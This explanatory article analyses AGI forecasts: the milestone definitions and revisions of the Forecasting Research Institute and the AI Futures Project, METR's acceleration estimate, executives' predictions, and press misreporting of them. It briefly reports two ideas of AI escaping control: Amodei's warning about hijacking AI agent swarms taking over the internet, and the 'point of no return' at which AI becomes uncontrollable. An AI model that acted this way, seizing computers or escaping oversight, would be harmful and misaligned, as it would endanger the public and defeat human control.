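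The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's votes, which can be scored, rather than about the world, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that a stubborn panellist who would call any future "rapid" can still give useful information by predicting what the others will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but replied that a single question can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. A forecaster could give an even chance of the panel saying "rapid" because they expect AI to have an even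 chance of rapid progress, or because they think the panel will answer at random.

### What a majority of panellists will agree on

The AGI question in Wave 8 also asked panellists to predict what the panel would agree on. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the results in those terms, but the heading above them gives 2050 as the median date for AGI. A reader could easily miss that this date depends on the panel's agreement.

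AGI's arrival and the panel's agreement that it exists could be years apart. Panellists would need evidence that one system beats excellent professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and if collecting it took three years, they would agree three years after AGI arrived. They might also agree too early, after an impressive release that fails the definition in a few occupations nobody has tested. The institute plans to run LEAP through 2028, so a forecaster who says 2050 is predicting the opinion of a panel that may not exist by then and whose future members nobody knows.

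titotal suggested that the institute ask panellists for their own probability of each scenario, and separately how they expect the panel to vote. The same pair of questions would work for AGI. Panellists could say when they expect a system that meets the definition to exist, and how long after that they expect most of the panel to agree. The institute could still score the forecast of the vote, and readers would have a date for AGI as well as a date for the panel's verdict.

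## One team's forecasts for a sequence of milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute asks hundreds of people to date one kind of AGI, while at the AI Futures Project a few forecasters each date several milestones and revise the dates every few months. The project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which an AI takes over coding at a fictional company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later.

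In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host asked why the scenario put superhuman AI in 2027. Lifland first asked which kind of superhuman AI the host meant, because the answer depends on the milestone.

### What each milestone requires

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term "AGI" with narrower milestones. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced its current forecasting model, gives a short description of each milestone and a stricter test for it.

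| Milestone | Description | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI fully automates a company's coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone codes as fast as the human coders would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI fully automates AI research | AI qualifies as an AC and, using 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff who are all as skilled as the top researcher |
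| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, and could do any 10% of them at once with half the country's AI computing power |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI could do the same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

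Each test is based on what the AI could do if it were available today, so the standard does not rise as people become more productive with AI.

Human coders would still be useful once AI reached the Automated Coder milestone. The test compares a company that has only AI coders with one that has only human coders, and leaves out the usual case, in which they work together. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that when AI reaches this milestone, it will make coding 20 times as fast as it would be without AI. AI alone would then match humans alone, and the two together would produce 20 times as much as either. A company that then gave up either its human coders or its AI would lose 95% of its coding output. The project therefore also describes the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Someone who hears only "full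 automation of coding" will probably assume that the company no longer has any engineers.

The April 2025 forecasts used a harder milestone, the Superhuman Coder (SC). An SC had to match a company with 30 copies of each coder, all as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the working hours. The project's earlier definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher required the same speed and number of copies, but the December 2025 version dropped both requirements.

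The description and the test for TED-AI differ in difficulty. Most people with remote jobs are not top experts, so AI might be able to do 95% of those jobs before it could match top experts at virtually everything. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues described TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which raises the share from 95% to 100% and adds office work that people do in person. The last few per cent could take much longer to reach. In Gruetzemacher's survey, the expected wait doubled when the threshold rose from 90% to 99% of human tasks.

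### How the model gets from one milestone to the next

The project's model simulates the leading AI company as AI takes over more of its research. In the first stage, AI becomes able to do all the coding. The original version extended the trend in METR's time horizons until it reached the length the forecaster thought an Automated Coder would need. The model adjusts this trend for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI's own contribution to research, and the possibility that longer horizons become easier to reach.

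No measurement establishes which time horizon corresponds to an AC. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because he found a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, so impressive. Three years is about 1.6 doublings from one year. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, the cut alone would bring the AC date forward by about six months, although the definition of an AC stayed the same.

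*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two other ways of dating an AC, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently adds 100% to a programmer's speed, and that the added amount doubles every five months. An AC corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, or 1,900% added. Reaching that takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date, mainly because the doublings become faster as AI takes over more of the work. Kokotajlo got similar dates from time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed, and became somewhat more confident in them as a result.

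The second stage runs from AC to SAR. An AC can run experiments quickly, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. The project calls this skill research taste. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

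After SAR, AI improves itself without human researchers. Good ideas become harder to find as research advances, but better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, and the balance between the two determines whether progress accelerates. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, if improving taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would typically take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings became faster in 38% of simulations. ASI follows SAR within months in some simulations, while in others progress slows until the company gets more computing power.

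The model tracks skill at AI research, and the project calls its translation of that skill into general abilities "very rough". TED-AI and ASI are milestones of general ability, so their forecast dates depend on this translation as well as on every earlier step in the model.

### The dates, forecast by forecast

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. It has gaps because the project publishes some of its forecasts only as charts. The TED-AI dates for April 2026 are based on the project's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

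| Forecast made | Forecaster | Automated coding | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 (SC) | | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 (SC) | | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Early 2032 | | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | | About mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 | | About mid-2033 |
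| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | End of 2028 | |
| August 2026 | Lifland | January 2030 | | |
| November 2026 | Both | 2027 at the latest | 2027 | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 (range across all the authors) |

The November date for automated coding follows from the definitions. Any SAR also counts as an AC, so a forecaster who expects an SAR in 2027 must expect an AC by then too.

All the dates moved later between April 2025 and January 2026. The project attributes this more to improvements in its model than to new evidence. When it ran its old and new models on the same milestone, the SC, with Lifland's settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Lifland's forecast for coding moved by more than the table shows, because the 2030 date was for a harder milestone than the 2032 date.

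Lifland's gap between automated coding (AC) and TED-AI grew from one year in April 2025 to almost three years in January 2026 and about three in April. Kokotajlo's grew from less than a year to about one. In August, Kokotajlo's dates for AC and SAR alone were more than a year apart. The team had just added to its model the time a company needs to train a new AI with each round of improvements, which slows progress after AC.

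In November the gap shrank sharply. Suppose one of the authors gave SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 35% chance, the bottom of the range. If TED-AI comes only after SAR, these forecasts imply a 58% chance that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 given that SAR does. For an author at the top of the range, the chance is at least 65%. Seven months earlier, Lifland's median dates for automated coding and TED-AI were three years apart, although the difference between two medians is only a rough guide to the time a forecaster expects between the events.

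In January 2026, Lifland's gap between AC and TED-AI was also about half as long as the model's, which was almost six years. With Lifland's settings, the model put AC in late 2030 and TED-AI in about mid-2036. Lifland moved the AC date a year and a half later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, and moved the TED-AI date a year and a half earlier because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research and on the wider economy.

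The two forecasters agree more about the near future than their medians suggest. In August Kokotajlo gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027, five months later. Their medians were 26 months apart, and their 90% dates, April 2030 and October 2070, were about 40 years apart. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, agreed with Kokotajlo on the 10% date and had a median of January 2029.

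The team also changed what its forecasts assume about the pace of AI development. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the team had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the authors had explicitly assumed no slowdown. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes the dates earlier for any author who had been allowing for a slowdown.

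### A graph of "AGI" medians built from other milestones

The project also publishes a graph of the two forecasters' "AGI" medians over time, starting in 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland. In this graph, AGI means TED-AI. For much of that period neither was forecasting TED-AI, so Lifland converted what they had said about other milestones. These are some of the conversions the AI Futures Project listed in January 2026.

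| Forecaster and date | Original forecast | Median on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 | 30% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 | 2070 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2020 | 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 | 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2020 | About 50% chance of the "point of no return" by 2030 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs automatable by 2027 (median) | 2027 |
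| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | "Intelligence explosion" in 2028 (median) | 2028 |
| Lifland, 2021 | About 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 | 2060 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman Coder in 2030 (median) | 2031 |

Kokotajlo's first two points required a guess about the years after 2040. If the yearly chance stays constant until the milestone arrives, a 30% chance within 22 years puts the median 43 years away, in 2061, and a 40% chance within 20 years puts it in 2047. Lifland's later figures of 2070 and 2050 imply that the yearly chance falls after 2040. If it fell more steeply, there might be no median. Lifland marks both conversions as tentative ("maybe").

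The "parity" forecast came from a Metaculus question that might resolve before TED-AI arrives. Lifland kept it in the series because Kokotajlo was interpreting the question as something like TED-AI at the time. Critics of Metaculus's AGI questions suspect that forecasters answer according to their own idea of the milestone instead of the written criteria, and this is a documented case of it.

The fastest drop on Kokotajlo's graph, from 2050 to 2030, happened within 2020, and the milestone changed at the same time. The point of no return could come before TED-AI, for example if AI systems weaker than top experts in many fields are already impossible to control. Kokotajlo could therefore have given the point of no return a 50% chance by 2030 and expected TED-AI some years later. But by August 2021 he gave 2029 as his median for "AI timelines" in general, so most of the drop was probably a real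 change of mind, though his views may have changed more slowly than the graph suggests.

The 2023 forecast is closer to TED-AI, since both concern remote jobs. It requires AI to be able to do 99% of them, while TED-AI requires 95%, so a consistent forecaster would date TED-AI to the same year or earlier. The "intelligence explosion" forecast in April 2025 is a process of accelerating progress, and its start and end could be a year apart. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for it moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

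Lifland's 2060 forecast was for transformative AI, so it may include years of adoption that TED-AI does not require. The 2031 date came from adding one year to the median for an SC. That one-year gap was a forecast of how fast progress would be after coding is automated, and Lifland soon lengthened it. With the three-year gap from early 2026 and the same SC date, the result would have been 2033. On the graph, Lifland's AGI median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026, and the longer gap caused about half of that delay.

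The graph is still good evidence that, between 2020 and 2024, both forecasters came to expect advanced AI much sooner. Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2032 in just over three years, and the difference between transformative AI and TED-AI can't plausibly explain a 28-year shift. Individual steps of a year or two are less reliable because they are about as large as the errors that a conversion can introduce. Lifland also plotted a forecast such as "2030" at the middle of the year when there was no more precise date. From January 2026 on, the points are direct forecasts of TED-AI and need no conversion, apart from the assumption about slowdowns that changed in August.

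### Why every date moved in November

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR measured progress with a combined score from many tests, which had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then. It estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

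METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was very uncertain. The AI Futures Project combined the two estimates. Progress at 1.9 times the historical rate is 0.9 above it, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. In the *AI 2027* scenario, progress reaches that rate in about April 2027, five months later than November 2026.

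The estimate surprised the team, which had concluded in August that AI progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed and that AI's contribution to software research was further behind the scenario than other measures were. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

The milestone definitions stayed the same, but all the dates moved because the model treats the milestones as successive points on one path. Faster progress brings the AC sooner, which speeds up AI research earlier and so brings forward SAR and TED-AI. The team also estimated the date of SAR with several simpler methods.

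| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up of research per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of its research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
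| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These dates for a single milestone, from one team in one week, are more than a year apart. The February date deserves the least weight. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the team had to discard more than 96% of the model's simulations to get it, and the remaining ones have the most aggressive assumptions about automation. If the model was wrong for a reason other than its automation assumptions, those simulations could be a poor guide to what happens next. When the team also required the simulations to show AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. The team looked for the source of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

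METR published the rising test scores behind the factor of 1.9, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other companies speed up their research. The 80% figure, and therefore the factor of 1.7, depends largely on METR's judgment of evidence that readers can't see.

### Did the revision go too far?

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development down, Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. This is a smaller disagreement than the one Mowshowitz has with people who now expect full superintelligence in 2027, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

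Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more detailed case. Tadepalli's earlier explainer largely confirmed METR's findings, but Tadepalli became less comfortable with that position. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a major cause of faster progress, but did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. A model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt implies that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI.

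That factor alone would explain between a quarter and a third of METR's acceleration, depending on whether one adds or multiplies the effects. METR guesses that all causes other than AI explain about a fifth. The objection therefore lowers AI's share somewhat, but it doesn't support Tadepalli's stronger view that experimental computing power mattered about as much as AI's help, unless computing power grew faster than in this example.

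Tadepalli also doubts the reported gains in productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. A factor of seven would be enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, close to the AI Futures Project's figure. But by Tadepalli's calculation, a company whose researchers really worked seven times as fast would rather dismiss 98% of them than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. This implies that AI makes their work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

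The OpenAI answers probably understate AI's total effect, because the comparison was with an older AI model rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be larger than the survey implies, but only slightly. Google DeepMind has recently caught up in public tests even though its own figures on automating research look less dramatic than METR's account of Anthropic, which also suggests that the effect is modest.

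The objection most relevant to the definitions is about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect a long wait for TED-AI often accept that AI will automate AI research, but argue that progress in other fields will depend on collecting data there, which takes time however good the researchers are. METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds, because its evidence is about AI's ability to speed up AI research. Tadepalli finds the argument plausible but doesn't fully endorse it.

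The AI Futures Project's November forecast moved the dates for SAR and TED-AI together because its model translates research skill into general ability. The project calls this translation very rough, and METR did not test it. Someone who accepts the factor of 1.7 but rejects the translation can expect an SAR in 2027 and TED-AI in the 2030s.

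## Company leaders' dates and news headlines

The heads of AI companies usually give their dates in essays, interviews and social media posts, and often leave the milestone vague, whereas the AI Futures Project publishes a test for each of its milestones. 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts from five groups and gave a definition of AGI for every group except company leaders, whose date it marked "Unclear definition". It still gave the leaders' views some weight, because they see new systems first and had been among the most accurate about recent progress.

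### What three executives said in 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". As Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand, and it has no agreed threshold or date, so no event could prove Altman wrong. He also said that governments will need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. If the singularity didn't come, he could say those limits had prevented it.

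OpenAI has given a date for a more definite milestone, automated AI research. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, named March 2028, as Ryan Greenblatt recounts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Pachocki called the company's dates "internal goals" and said it might be quite wrong about them. A company can sensibly aim for something it thinks has a 20% chance of happening, so a goal is weak evidence of the median forecast of the people who set it.

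Elon Musk's latest prediction, from 31 August, is firmer. He wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", meaning any task that involves no physical work. A single digital task at which people still beat AI would refute this, if both sides agreed on how to compare the two. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares the new prediction with Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, concludes that Musk quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. He twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply.

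Musk changed the milestone as well as the date. A system that is superhuman at everything digital would presumably count as smarter than any one person, but a system could be smarter overall and still lose to specialists at some digital tasks. The 2026 milestone is therefore probably harder, and Musk could have expected the easier one before the end of 2027. The 2024 guess still failed on Marcus's reading, but the gap between the two dates doesn't measure how far Musk's expectations moved.

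Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two short-range warnings in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as one in a recent incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Only a disaster could confirm this warning, because nobody would run the experiment. He also said he expected the capabilities of Anthropic's systems to be "quite scary" in six months to a year, but there is no test for "quite scary". The headline of Ma (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, described a frightening event instead of capabilities: "Something terrifying could happen in a matter of months".

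### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which he defined in an essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and repeated word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Powerful AI has these properties:

- Intelligence: it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
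- Access: it can use everything a person working remotely can use, including the internet, and does so with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
- Independence: it can work alone for hours, days or weeks on a task, and asks for clarification as a good employee would.
- Body: it has none, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Scale: the computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or together.

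Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The scale condition makes the milestone harder to meet than most definitions of AGI, because a system with the required intelligence would not qualify if it were too expensive to run in large numbers. AI can already do some of Amodei's examples, such as proving unsolved theorems, so someone judging by those examples might say that powerful AI has partly arrived.

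Anthropic has dated this milestone several times, and the strength of the claim varies more than the date does.

| When | Where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the White House science office | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
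| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "as little as 1–2 years away", but possibly considerably further |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "likely" if AI's scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" |

The blog post makes the strongest claim of these, and it attributes its date to the 2024 essay, in which Amodei had only called 2026 possible. Greenblatt noticed the discrepancy. He also pointed out that the submission said powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029, and took this to imply a probability of perhaps 80% of powerful AI by then.

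In January 2026 Amodei presented "1–2 years away" as a repeat of the 2024 essay's forecast. But the essay's earliest date was 2026, and one to two years from January 2026 is 2027 or 2028. The earliest date had moved later by a year or more, which is easy to miss when a forecast is given as a number of years from the present.

News reports can strengthen a claim, as the company's blog post did. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes to Amodei a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses will be a reality within a year or two. Amodei did write that there was a strong chance it could come very soon, but he gave one to two years as the shortest wait, and Axios's sentence omits the possibility of a much longer one. Axios also quotes a second forecast from the essay, that AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if progress continues at its present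 rate. This forecast has a broader milestone, a later date and a condition, but readers could easily take the two for one forecast.

### Greenblatt's test

In November 2025 Greenblatt tried to make Anthropic's prediction falsifiable. He started from Amodei's definition and asked which work such a system could take over. His answer had three parts:

- AI research: the system could advance AI with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
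- Other science: in most relevant fields, it could do virtually all the research work at any one company or laboratory that people can do remotely.
- Office work: it could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America at once.

Greenblatt reads "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but allows the first half. He would call the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of the three. He regards AI research as the minimum and the easiest part to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. The other two could take longer to judge because someone would have to give the system the background knowledge for each job.

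Under this test, an AI that had automated AI research by July 2027 but still failed at most office jobs would be neither a clear hit nor a clear miss. AI companies are trying hardest to achieve the minimum, which is automating AI research, so this is a likely way for the prediction to end in an argument.

The test also needs a probability. Greenblatt takes "we expect" to mean more than 50% and "could" to mean perhaps 25% or more, and puts Anthropic's forecast at about 50%. His own figure was around 6%. For an observer undecided between them, a miss would favour Greenblatt by only 1.9 to 1, because it has a 94% chance if he is right and a 50% chance if Anthropic is. A hit would favour Anthropic by more than 8 to 1. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio for a miss would fall to about 1.25 to 1. Greenblatt therefore wanted Anthropic to make predictions for the months before 2027 as well, so that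 observers would not have to rely on a single outcome.

### Why Greenblatt doubted the date

Since Anthropic had published almost no such intermediate predictions, Greenblatt constructed some. He judged that powerful AI falls between two milestones of the *AI 2027* scenario, at a level AI reaches there in September 2027, and that real progress in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. To produce powerful AI by March 2027, AI companies would have to make 27 months of the scenario's progress in 17 months, so he compressed its timeline to about 60% of the original length. On the compressed timeline, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September, and does virtually all research engineering by December.

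Greenblatt expected progress to be three or four times slower than this, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast at the end of 2026. He based this mainly on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. If their trend continued, by the end of 2026 AI would succeed at 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. He thought AI would do worse on the messier work inside companies, and that it usually takes more than a year to go from matching decent engineers to matching the best ones.

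He also considered why progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up AI research, but he estimated that making engineers effectively ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only about 70%. A great algorithmic breakthrough could also greatly speed up progress, but he thought these came about once a decade. The counterargument he found most persuasive was that AI could barely do independent software work 18 months earlier and was now fairly good at it, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering. Even then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, because going from automated engineering to AI that can do nearly any remote job might take one to four years.

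### Where the prediction stands in December 2026

Anthropic's prediction has not yet failed. "Late 2026" is nearly over, but Greenblatt's deadline is almost seven months away. Amodei had already loosened the claim in June, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, continue "for only a year or two longer". That points to mid-2027 at the earliest, and possibly mid-2028.

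Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. According to Todd, AI reached a three-hour time horizon at 80% success in April, eight months ahead of the trend. Greenblatt had expected AI companies' revenue to reach an annual rate of about $100 billion by May 2027, but Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached it by July 2026. The AI Futures Project's November estimate was that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that a speed-up of that size corresponds to engineers working ten times as fast, which is beyond even the compressed timeline. This conversion is rough because AI may also help with work other than engineering, and the factor of 1.7 is uncertain.

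AI is well behind the compressed timeline on task length. Under that timeline, by September 2026 AI would have been completing 90% of engineering tasks that take people a few weeks. In October, Todd thought AI was on track to reach an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of the year. METR's benchmark differs from work inside a company, but that hardly explains the gap between six hours and a few weeks.

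The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but most of its methods give a date of July or later. That milestone roughly matches the first part of Greenblatt's test, and powerful AI also requires the other two. So even forecasters who recently moved their dates much earlier seem to expect Anthropic's prediction to fail, if narrowly. Greenblatt's conditions for revising his forecast also suggest the prediction will fail. He wrote that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15% if, by June 2026, engineers were working three times as fast and AI usually completed tasks of several weeks. The first condition may have been met by now, but the second apparently hasn't.

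A deliberate slowdown makes a missed forecast harder to interpret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by July, Anthropic can say that it chose to go more slowly. The March 2025 prediction included no assumption about a slowdown, so as worded it would still be wrong. A fair assessment would also consider how much of the delay was due to that choice.

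Anthropic's leaders have also given dates for events other than powerful AI. In June the company wrote that AI able to design and improve its successors without people could arrive within two years, or sooner, as 龙 reports in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, an article in Chinese. In *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in October to expect rapid change, and wrote in his introduction to the speech that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that the company has already crossed this threshold. Because the threshold concerns the speed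 of progress, a company can cross it long before its systems match Nobel Prize winners.

### The forecast that newspapers "delayed"

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had been pushed back. The AI Futures Project had published its new model the month before, and Kokotajlo had indeed moved to later dates. The project objected to how the articles described the change and listed three errors.

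Articles in the Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo had considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028, so he had thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also compared the old most likely year with a date from the new model, and the Post compared that year with Kokotajlo's new medians too. The model's date came from a single run with every setting at its median value, which can give a very different date from the median of many runs in which the settings vary. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run with median settings gives four years. But the nine equally likely combinations total 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11,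 11 and 18 years, so the median total is ten.

The third error was that the same four newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The model's website opened with Lifland's settings, as noted at the top left. The project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

The table shows how much these choices matter. AGI here again means TED-AI.

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
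|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year, old and new | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median, old and new | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old most likely year and new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's old most likely year and the model with Lifland's settings | 2027 | Mid-2036 | About 9 years |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. They differ because Kokotajlo's distribution became wider as well as later. The project accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, so journalists could easily have missed them.

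Several headlines also treated the forecast dates as dates for human extinction, a mistake the project did not list. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The dates were for what AI would be able to do, and extinction is a separate event that may never follow.

Forecasters can also drop details from their own headlines. In the title of its November update, the AI Futures Project wrote that it looks as if the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the post, it made the weaker claim that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose.

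### Why nobody can grade "AGI 2027"

The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, includes the forecast "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. If by December 2027 AI could run an AI laboratory's research by itself but couldn't do the work of an excellent lawyer or assemble a model car, people could argue about whether it met the definition in OpenAI's charter. It would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation, or Metaculus's, which includes assembling a model car. Whoever graded the forecast would have to choose a definition after seeing the result, and could choose the one that gave the answer they wanted.

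Even with a definition, the forecast would be ambiguous. It gives no probability, so readers can't tell whether its writers would be surprised if it were wrong. It is also unclear whether "2027" means "during 2027" or "by the end of 2027". If AGI already exists, as some people say, the forecast is wrong on the first reading and correct on the second.

### How leaders do when their claims are specific

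Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. Readers who had taken "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. Other groups were too pessimistic, sometimes by a much larger margin. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem until about 2054, but OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd himself forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September.

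AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores forecasts more strictly than Todd and gets a different result. It counted five forecasts as settled by August, one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses were by Amodei, Musk and Altman. The Ledger marks a forecast as missed if the event hasn't happened by its deadline, whether it is late by a month or a decade, while Todd asks how late it was. Both methods are reasonable, but the Ledger's is little help in deciding whether to plan for an event soon. The Ledger also covers only the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

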